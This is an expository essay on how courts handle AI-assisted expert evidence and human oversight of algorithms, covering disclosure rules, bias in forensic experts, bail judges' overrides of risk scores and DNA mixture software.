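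A fake citation is easy to catch because anyone can look for the article. But a report whose references are all correct could still contain a chatbot's error about how often to calibrate a gas detector.

In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case, an independent social worker used Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for the child. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the work considerable weight. The judge's caution makes sense, because a court asks for such an assessment largely to learn what a trained person made of the family. But it leaves the court to decide a child's future with less help than it asked for.

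### Declaring it or asking first

Most of these experts' AI use came to light by accident or under questioning, but England and Wales may soon require experts to declare it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published its final report on the subject in October 2026. Experts would declare whenever AI had generated or influenced the substance of a report, with enough detail for others to scrutinise the evidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

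Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter rule than experts and would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The rules differ because a court wants an ordinary witness's own memory in the witness's own words, and a chatbot can only contaminate it. An expert may use any reliable method, so the court mainly needs to know which method the expert used.

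Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* reports that in the summer the Council's working group was still asking whether existing safeguards such as cross-examination might be enough. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* describes an earlier, stricter proposal, under which experts would have named every AI tool they used for anything beyond transcription and similar chores. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the group, now expects them to name the tool only exceptionally. That spares experts from listing every program that includes some AI. But if a chatbot has shaped the opinion, an opponent who wants to repeat the expert's question needs to know which chatbot the expert used.

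Smith told an expert witness conference in November that experts should start disclosing their AI use straight away, beginning with the solicitors who instruct them. Those who didn't could expect searching questions in cross-examination. She thought the main danger was "the erosion of independent judgment" and experts handing their opinions over to an AI agent.

An expert can declare that AI influenced a report, but the declaration is a poor guide to whether her judgement has eroded. An expert who means to write that the evidence is weak may settle on "moderate" after a chatbot rates it strong, and honestly believe that this was her view all along. If she writes down a provisional conclusion before opening the program, she leaves a record of any change, and the other side can ask what justified it. The engineer in the axe case did this, perhaps without intending to, by finishing his report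 first.

Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has barred experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. An expert who wants permission must identify the program, explain its intended use and benefit, and say which documents it will receive. If the judge agrees, the finished report must disclose which parts relied on AI and include a record of how the expert used it, such as the prompts.

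Under this rule, Autenrieth would have had to describe his plan to a judge before he started, and he probably would not have quoted his first prompt. The rule also protects the client, who finds out whether the method is acceptable before paying for the report. But applications cost money, which matters more in a dispute over a garden wall than in one over a factory explosion. The judge also has to rule on the program before seeing what it produces. And the rule does not stop an expert who is willing to hide the use of a chatbot from the judge as well as from opponents.

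The rule also depends more on the type of technology than on how much it affects the expert's conclusions. It covers a chatbot that tidies an expert's paragraphs, but probably not a deep-learning program that only scores the similarity of two shoe prints, because that program generates no text or images. Yet the score could determine the examiner's conclusion. The English test of influence on the substance seems better aimed, though harder to apply.

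Sometimes full disclosure by the expert isn't enough, because an expert can answer every question honestly and still be unable to justify how somebody else designed the tool. In *M v F* (2026), a father challenged a welfare report by an officer of Cafcass, the English agency that advises family courts, partly because the agency used an assessment tool that it had not published. Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* reports that the judge questioned whether it was fair to rely on tools that neither the parties nor the court could properly examine. The judge still dismissed the father's application.

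### Output with no witness

All these rules depend on having an expert to question. Proposed Rule 707, which the American federal rule-makers published for comment in August 2025, is meant to cover machine output that a party offers without one. If Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness, the judge could admit the output only if it met Rule 702's standards. The drafters had in mind, for example, a program used to assess whether two works are similar enough to suggest copying. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

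The Justice Department opposed even publishing the draft. Three objections to the rule seem strongest. First, someone has to explain to the judge how the program works and what data its developers used. That person will usually be an expert, in which case Rule 702 already applies and the new rule adds nothing. Second, some critics feared that a rule for evidence without experts would encourage lawyers to do without them, although the drafters disclaimed that aim in their note. Third, it is unclear what counts as a simple instrument. A thermometer surely does, but a breath tester also gives a single number, and the one in *State v. Chun* had a fault in its code.

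These objections partly conflict. If proving reliability nearly always takes an expert, the rule would push parties back towards calling one, which is what supporters of the compromise want. But it would disadvantage people who can't afford an expert, such as a defendant who wants to rely on a phone's location data.

In June 2026 the proposal went back for further study, and a conference in October took up the subject again. Rule 707 is still a proposal, so the gap remains. The rule would not have affected the Houston report even if it had been in force, because Autenrieth was there to testify.

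### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act makes the compromise a duty for those who build and use certain systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They should also stay alert to automation bias, which Citron blamed for some of the uncorrected mistakes in Colorado. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

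The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, some that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence, and some that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. It fits private experts less well. An expert appointed by a German judge might be working on the court's behalf, but one hired by a party to write a report probably isn't.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives organisations more time to find out whether human oversight works, and the evidence so far suggests they need that time.

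### Whether the person improves the result

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Each had measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did together. If $H$, $M$ and $T$ stand for those three scores, the machine helps the person when $T > H$. Combining them is worthwhile on accuracy alone only when

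$$T > \max(H, M)$$

On average, people and machines working together did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, which is a small to moderate loss.

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the combination 90%. Overall, combinations tended to beat both the person and the machine when the person was more accurate, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was more accurate. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the machine is wrong. The listeners who saw the voice-comparison program's ratios also did worse than the program alone.

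This is a problem for the compromise, because it suggests the expert adds the least accuracy where the machine is best. But courts should be careful about applying the averages to individual cases. The experiments date from before mid-2023, few resembled a court case, and many of the participants were not specialists. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between answers. Writing an expert report involves both, so a chatbot could improve the prose while making the opinion worse.

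More recent experiments with doctors are closer to expert work, and their results are not very reassuring. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with the usual reference sources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's advice on three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. Despite their professional qualifications, the doctors did not reliably distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Those in the first study apparently ignored a good deal of correct advice, and those in the second followed some that was wrong.

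Better machines can make it harder for an expert to catch their mistakes. If a program is wrong in one case out of 200 and an expert reviews four cases a week, she will come across about one mistake a year. She gets little practice at spotting mistakes, and every correct answer gives her another reason to trust the next one.

Courts could let the expert explain the program's result but not change it. In the hotel review experiment, that would have avoided the four-point loss that people caused. The expert could also tell the parties how the program works and how often it errs. But she could only mention the shoe sale, not change the result because of it, and she would have to answer most questions about the result by saying that the program produced it. To answer for an opinion more fully, an expert must be free to reject it, and courts that want this may have to accept some loss of accuracy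 in ordinary cases. The size of that loss depends on how experts use their freedom, which researchers have studied by following up their overrides.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green looked at 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt programs that are too unreliable or secretive to use at all.

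The *Loomis* ruling, which relied on the sentencing judge to put a secret risk score in context, is an example of what worries him. If judges can't tell when such a score is wrong, their involvement is a weak reason to allow it.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before the public reviews the plan. This is reasonable for a benefits agency that will use one program on thousands of claims. It is harder for an engineer giving evidence about a single explosion, because nobody can test his oversight beforehand. For such an expert, declarations, prompt logs and cross-examination may be the best checks available.

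### Blame without control

Even when human oversight fails to catch mistakes, it determines who gets blamed for them. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

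One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline industry had spent decades giving pilots less to do, which helped leave them unprepared to take over.

This description fits Autenrieth poorly, because he chose the tool, wrote the prompts and put his name to the result. It better describes the Colorado caseworkers who finalised a benefits computer's decisions, or a Cafcass officer who has to defend an unpublished tool that she didn't choose. It could also come to describe experts whose employers expect a chatbot to double their output. If such an expert misses an error, the court can criticise her by name and may not mention the employer that halved her time for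 checking.

The expert may also not be accountable to the people harmed by a mistake. Since *Jones v Kaney* (2011), clients in England have been able to sue their own experts for negligence. The ruling gave no such right to the opposing party, who may have lost a home or a child because of the expert's report. Cross-examination protects that party only if someone spots the mistake before the court decides the case.

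Some of the responsibility can fall on the lawyers who put experts forward. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* discusses American professional rules under which lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, and must act if they find out later. This duty is easy to meet, since a lawyer who never asks how an expert wrote a report will seldom know that anything is wrong with it. Moye's more practical lesson from Houston was that lawyers should find out how their own experts work before an opponent subpoenas the prompts.

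## Does case context make experts more accurate or less?

Knowing about a local shoe sale can improve an examiner's opinion on a shoe mark, but hearing that the suspect has confessed may make it worse. Researchers have tested both effects of case context, though rarely in the same experiment.

### Experts who contradicted themselves

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer and a Muslim. Several other fingerprint experts agreed, and the authorities jailed him. The FBI admitted its mistake after Spanish police traced the print to someone else.

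Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used a famous FBI fingerprint error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. During their normal work, a colleague gave each of them two prints and said these were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched. In reality, each pair came from one of that expert's own cases, and the expert had declared it a match about five years earlier. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

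Only one of the five examiners called the prints a match again. Three now said that the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Five people is a tiny sample. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the others had changed their minds, roughly a tenth would still have been vulnerable. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but the size of the problem remains unknown. Even if the five had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of experts changing their minds from about 28% to 99%.

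The experiment also had no comparison group of experts who saw their old prints again without the Madrid story. Some people would have changed their answers anyway. In an FBI-backed study from 2012, examiners who saw the same prints again after several months repeated about 90% of their matches. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing an answer, the chance that at least four would do so is

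$$5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. Even if the prints were so difficult that each expert had a 30% chance of changing, it would be only about 3%. The story therefore probably did affect their answers.

The story was unusually strong, though, because it nearly gave away the answer. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) reports a later experiment in which fingerprint specialists checked a comparison. Background information again influenced them, but less than it influenced untrained people, so expertise seems to give some protection. In both experiments, the background made specialists less willing to declare a match. Courts usually worry about the opposite mistake, a false match like the one the FBI made with Mayfield.

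### Seventeen readings of one DNA mixture

In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) looked for the same problem in DNA analysis. They used a mixture (a sample with DNA from several people) from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against other suspects in return for a lighter sentence. The laboratory's analyst knew something about the case, according to Forensic Resources' *DNA mixture analysis*. The laboratory concluded that it could not exclude a suspect named Robinson.

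Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the case context, to 17 other DNA examiners. *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*, in Your Expert Witness, reports that twelve excluded Robinson, four called the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the laboratory.

This is good evidence of noise, because 17 experts with identical data gave three different answers. It is weaker evidence of bias. If one analyst in 17 would have reached the laboratory's conclusion without knowing the story, the original analyst may have been that one. That would be quite a coincidence in a case picked at random, but researchers may be more likely to pick a case whose result already looks odd. Georgia freed Robinson in 2020 after a new analysis of the DNA, which suggests that the majority was right but doesn't show why the laboratory was wrong.

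### When background is part of the diagnosis

A plea bargain has no bearing on whose DNA is in a sample. It is much harder for forensic pathologists, the doctors who examine bodies to establish how people died, to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

For *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (2021), Dror and several co-authors, some of them pathologists, asked 133 forensic pathologists to read about a young child who had died of a head injury soon after reaching hospital. The medical facts were the same in both versions of the case, but in the first the child was Black and the caregiver was the mother's boyfriend, while in the second the child was white and the caregiver was a grandmother. Pathologists given the first version were more likely to call the death a homicide and less likely to call it an accident. The researchers also studied ten years of Nevada death certificates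 for children under six and found that pathologists were more likely to choose homicide over accident when the child was Black.

Many pathologists objected strongly to the paper, and some wanted the journal to retract it. The critics argued that a patient's history is part of any diagnosis. A doctor who finds a fractured skull needs to know whether the child supposedly fell from a sofa or a third-floor window, because the question is whether the injury fits the explanation. They also argued that a mother's boyfriend is statistically more likely than a grandmother to kill a child, so a pathologist who considers this reasons correctly. And since the experiment changed the child's race and the caregiver together, nobody can tell which one changed the answers.

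The last objection is sound. Two more versions, one with a Black child and a grandmother and one with a white child and a boyfriend, would have separated the two effects. The Nevada certificates can't settle the matter either, because they record what pathologists decided, not what happened to the children.

The argument about statistics is only half right, because a fact can bear on what happened without bearing on the question the court has asked the doctor. Suppose that, for children with this kind of injury, the odds of homicide against accident are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a boyfriend's presence multiplies those odds by four and that the medical findings double them. The correct odds are

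$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 2 = 2$$

or about a 67% chance of homicide. Now suppose that the pathologist combines both facts into a single opinion, which raises the odds eightfold, and jurors take this to be purely medical. They already know about the boyfriend, so they multiply by four again. They reach odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, because they have counted him twice.

A death certificate gives a pathologist's overall judgment of how someone died, so the pathologist has good reason to use everything known about the case. A criminal court needs to know what the medical findings add to the rest of the evidence, and the same doctor often provides both opinions. Dror and his co-authors also warned that expectations can perpetuate themselves. If pathologists expect homicide in certain families and rule accordingly, their rulings enter the statistics that seem to justify the expectation.

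### Revealing the case in stages

Experts may need some background eventually, but they don't need all of it at the start. In 2008 eleven scientists and lawyers, including Allan Jamieson, the defence expert in *R v T*, proposed a procedure for DNA work called sequential unmasking. The proposal's lead author, the biologist Dan Krane, summarises the idea as reaching conclusions about the evidence sample before looking at the reference sample from the suspect. A 2015 version, with Dror as lead author, added that analysts should write those conclusions down.

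For the mark in the flowerbed, the stages might be as follows:

1. The examiner sees only the mark. She writes down its pattern, its likely size, its wear and any cuts or nicks that she can make out.
2. She receives the suspect's shoe and compares it with the mark. If she wants to change her earlier notes, she records the change and the reason.
3. A colleague gives her the relevant background, such as the condition of the soil, the time between the burglary and the arrest, and what local shops had been selling. She then decides how strongly the findings support the shoe.
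4. The colleague never tells her about the confession.

The order in which an examiner sees the print and the shoe matters because seeing the shoe first can make her reasoning circular. Once she has noticed a nick in the suspect's heel, she can easily find something like it in a blurred print. If she examined the print first and recorded no nick, her notes will show that she found it only after seeing the shoe.

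*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* applies a similar idea to advice from a machine. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain decided whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that made mistakes. People were more accurate when they had to give their own judgment before seeing the system's answer. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only weak evidence of how trained experts would behave.

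Staging the release of case information requires somebody else to read the file and decide which facts are relevant, which is awkward in a small laboratory with one footwear examiner. It is also hard to do in an autopsy, because the pathologist may need the history to choose which tests to run before the evidence is gone. But when a child has died, the pathologist could still describe the injuries in writing before learning who had been looking after the child, and report that description separately from any opinion about homicide.

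### Testing whether experts know something extra

Staged disclosure can keep out a confession, but it can't show that the expert knows anything useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, offer a simple way to think about this. Let $X$ stand for the recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. Let $U$ stand for relevant facts that nobody entered in the record, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as tiredness or a striking but uninformative detail. The machine's prediction $\hat{Y}_M$ and the human's prediction $\hat{Y}_H$ are then

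$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Practitioners have extra knowledge ($U$), but letting them use it carries a danger ($\varepsilon$). Comparing their overall accuracy with a program's can't separate the two. A doctor might notice something important that isn't in the record, yet weigh the recorded facts so badly that the program is still more accurate.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for $U$ without anyone having to say what it is. It works on past cases whose outcomes are known:

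1. Find pairs of cases with identical recorded inputs.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual predictions for those cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
5. See how often a shuffled set does as well as the real one. If it almost never does, the expert could tell apart cases that look identical in the record.

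Suppose two patients, Ann and Beth, have the same recorded test results, and a doctor admits Ann to hospital and sends Beth home. Ann then needs urgent treatment and Beth recovers, so both decisions were correct and swapping them would produce two errors. If the doctor had only the recorded results and random noise to go on, she would have been just as likely to admit Beth and send Ann home. Statistically, her prediction would be independent of the outcome given the recorded inputs. Pairs in which she made the same decision for both patients don't help the test, because swapping those decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged. When there are no more exact pairs, the researchers can use near matches, but this makes the test less reliable.

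The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask about them. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days.

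Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If swapping were equally likely to add or remove errors, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur less than once in ten billion attempts. The doctors clearly knew something that the nine facts left out. But swapping would not have changed accuracy in the other 956 pairs, so this is much stronger evidence that the doctors had extra knowledge than that it improved many decisions.

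The doctors were not more accurate than the score overall:

| Who is admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Patients needing care who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

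The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which no hospital would accept. A cut-off of 2 is a more realistic alternative to the doctors' judgment. It would have led to about 400 fewer unnecessary admissions than the doctors' decisions did, but would have missed about 30 more patients who needed care.

Combining the doctors' judgment with the score should work better than using either alone, because the doctors have extra knowledge and ignoring the score would mean continuing to admit too many people. But the test doesn't show how to combine them. It can also mislead if the expert's decision affects the outcome. For example, a patient who is already in hospital may be more likely to get urgent treatment, which would make the decision to admit her look better than it was. At these hospitals, a different specialist usually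 decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what people do with extra facts when they can overrule a program. It follows 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States through 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A program scored that risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

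Checking the overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on a different bail study, attributes the difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve.

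Angelova and colleagues could not observe how detained people would have behaved if released, but they could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Lenient judges therefore released many people of the sort that strict judges detained. The researchers used the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate how people would behave if everyone at a given level of risk were released.

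They then compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate, so that nobody looked unskilled merely for being lenient. If $M_j$ is the share of people released by judge $j$ who missed court or were arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the share if the program had released the same number of people, the cost of the judge's discretion is

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of them get into trouble. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have gotten into trouble, her choices raised the share of released defendants who get into trouble by $\Delta M_j$ = 2/80, or 2.5 percentage points.

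The real average was similar, at 2.4 points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the margin of error is wide. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

The other 10% of judges beat the program, and their decisions generally had smaller racial disparities too. This was more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The judges who beat the program overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. Years of experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict which judges would beat it. Former police officers were less likely to, but the sample was small and the researchers had no firm explanation.

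The successful judges seem to have used different extra facts from the less successful ones. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' financial resources, and the less successful judges on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained too many people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address was a poor guide to risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low scores.

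These results are strong evidence against trusting judges just because they are experienced, but also against banning overrides completely, which would remove the best judges' contribution along with everyone else's mistakes. They are weak evidence about the value of meeting people, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted under five minutes. Most of the information the program lacked was in that report, so in principle somebody could have added it to the program.

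Judges may also follow or ignore a program for reasons unrelated to information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The recommendation may have made leniency less risky for the judge, perhaps because it could share the blame if things went wrong. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and then went back to normal, but misconduct hardly changed.

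### The Wisconsin trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a rather different result. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), and called it the first real-world experiment of its kind. In a random half of cases, the court received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation. The court chose between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, and a signature bond, where the defendant only has to sign.

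*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Judges agreed with the program's recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it and about 75% of the time when they saw it. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they were right. Following the program every time would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges, mainly because the program would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Llama 3, a language model now well behind newer systems, was also too harsh when given the same facts.

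Whether the judge or the program ranks higher depends partly on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary cash bail was only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then committed such a crime. None of the relative weights tested, from a hundredth to a hundred, clearly favoured the program.

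The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues set their program to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin program's recommendations unchanged. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without its advice imposed it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Judged by violence alone, most cash bail was unnecessary, so imposing it more often was likely to produce more mistakes. The same score might have performed better with a more lenient cut-off.

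The score may also have been poor. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report. When defendants had the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond if the court saw the score and 58% if it didn't. Yet across the whole trial, the rate of new arrests was 28% with the score and 27% without. The researchers' best guess is that the score was bad at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and that bail deterred very few people. They estimated that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect advice could have achieved little, and the trial is weak evidence about whether judges should be free to ignore good advice.

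Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review also finds mixed results in wider research comparing people with risk scores, and introducing scores into real courts has so far changed decisions modestly at most. In a large study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), bail judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, just as Goldberg's formulas had done better than clinicians. The review found little sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and overrides that add nothing are apparently a bigger problem for courts.

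### From bail judges to expert witnesses

Bail decisions are easy to study because they all involve the same narrow question, and researchers can count missed hearings and new arrests within months. Expert evidence is harder to study because a witness may face a question that comes up once in a career, and casework seldom reveals the right answer.

This makes the swap test hard to use. Only 44 of the emergency doctors' 1,000 pairs were informative. A forensic laboratory would need many pairs with the same recorded features but different true sources, and an independent way of knowing those sources. It could make test marks with known shoes, but these would come without the local knowledge practitioners say they use. Black-box studies also leave out this knowledge, so they can measure how well examiners compare shapes, but not whether knowing about a shoe sale helps.

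A bail judge spends a few minutes on a case and rarely has to defend a prediction, whereas an expert witness writes a report and may face cross-examination. We can't tell from the bail studies whether that pressure would discourage experts from departing from a procedure for weak reasons or teach them to make those reasons sound more convincing.

Experts hired by one side also know who is paying them, a powerful piece of irrelevant context that judges lack. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was larger on a checklist that required judgement about personality than on one based mostly on criminal history, which suggests that a stricter procedure limits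 this bias. Staged disclosure can't easily remove the bias, because experts generally have to know who hired them.

Some evidence from medicine favours giving experts context. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which a program's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also received contextual information. This supports the pathologists' view that a diagnosis should take history into account, although a patient's history is much more relevant to a diagnosis than a suspect's confession is to the examination of a shoe mark.

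### When discretion helps

Letting an expert depart from a procedure can improve accuracy only if she has relevant information that the procedure lacks. Experience is a poor substitute for that information, as the bail judges show. A court could therefore ask which fact justifies the departure and why the procedure doesn't already allow for it. The shoe sale is a good answer because the other side can check it with the shop. If the same fact keeps coming up, the laboratory should add it to the procedure and leave the expert's discretion for rarer facts.

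An expert also needs feedback to learn how much weight to give such a fact. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe experiments in which members of the public predicted reoffending. In one, participants learned immediately after each case whether they had been right, and they did fairly well compared with a commercial risk score. People did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. A bail judge gets one-sided feedback, because she may hear that someone she released committed a violent crime but can't find out that someone she detained would have behaved well. A laboratory can give an examiner more complete feedback by slipping marks from known shoes into her normal work and telling her the results afterwards.

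Someone has to keep irrelevant facts from influencing the expert, or at least make their influence visible. Where staged disclosure is practical, it is an easy way to do this, and the other side can question the expert about the notes from each stage. Telling experts to ignore what they know is not enough, since Dror and colleagues gave their fingerprint experts that instruction and the context still influenced them.

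A hunch that the expert can't explain is the hardest to assess. The emergency doctors may have relied partly on such hunches, and the swap test showed value in their decisions without any of them giving a reason, but it needed hundreds of patients. A court hearing one case can't run that test, so it has no good way to tell a valuable hunch from noise unless someone has already tested the expert's judgement on similar cases.

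## Does automation remove judgement or move it? DNA analysis

DNA laboratories already use software to work out whether someone's DNA is in a sample from several people, which examiners used to do by eye. Software could remove the noise that Dror and Hampikian found when 17 examiners read one mixture in three different ways. Yet in a Californian drug case, two leading programs analysed DNA from the same plastic bag and gave figures that differed by a factor of at least 50,000. Much of that difference came from choices people made before either program ran.

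### Why mixtures defeated manual methods

A forensic DNA profile covers about twenty places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. Everyone inherits one version of each locus, called an allele, from each parent. Someone with 10 repeats on one copy and 12 on the other has the type "10,12" at that locus. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, and an instrument draws a peak for each allele. More DNA makes a taller peak, and analysts measure the height in relative fluorescence units (rfu).

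DNA from one person produces one or two peaks at each locus, which are easy to read. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two people. At one locus, alleles 7 and 14 have peaks of about 600 rfu, while 10 and 12 have peaks of about 300. The obvious explanation is that a person with alleles 7 and 14 left twice as much DNA as a person with 10 and 12.

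A common manual method, the combined probability of inclusion, ignored this pattern. An examiner counted every peak above a set height, the analytical threshold, as an allele and "included" anyone whose alleles were all among those counted. Four alleles can form ten pairs, and about a quarter of the population has one of them. A suspect with genotype 10,12 therefore gets a likelihood ratio of only about 4 from this locus. A suspect with genotype 7,7 would get the same ratio, although they could hardly be one of two people who left these four peaks.

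Small samples are harder still to interpret. When there are only a few cells to copy, one of a person's alleles may leave no visible peak, which analysts call dropout. A stray fragment can add a peak that belongs to nobody in the mixture, and copying errors leave small false peaks beside real ones. To deal with these problems, American guidelines added a second, higher threshold in 2010. If any peak at a locus fell between the two thresholds, the examiner had to leave that locus out of the calculation. In the example the higher threshold is 320 rfu, so the two shorter peaks fall below it and the locus is excluded. Virginia's state laboratory found 375 cases in which the stricter method had made a result weaker or inconclusive.

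Examiners also had to decide how many people were in the mixture. Cole and Sola explain that four, five and six contributors might all be possible but not equally likely. Critics pointed out that an analyst could bias the result by settling on one reading before calculating how rare it was, because the calculation left out the other readings.

### How the software works

Probabilistic genotyping software tries many explanations for the peaks. Each explanation specifies a pair of alleles for each contributor, how much DNA each person left and how badly that DNA has degraded. The software calculates what peaks the explanation would produce, compares them with the real peaks, adjusts the explanation and tries again. It does this thousands of times, returning most often to the explanations that fit well.

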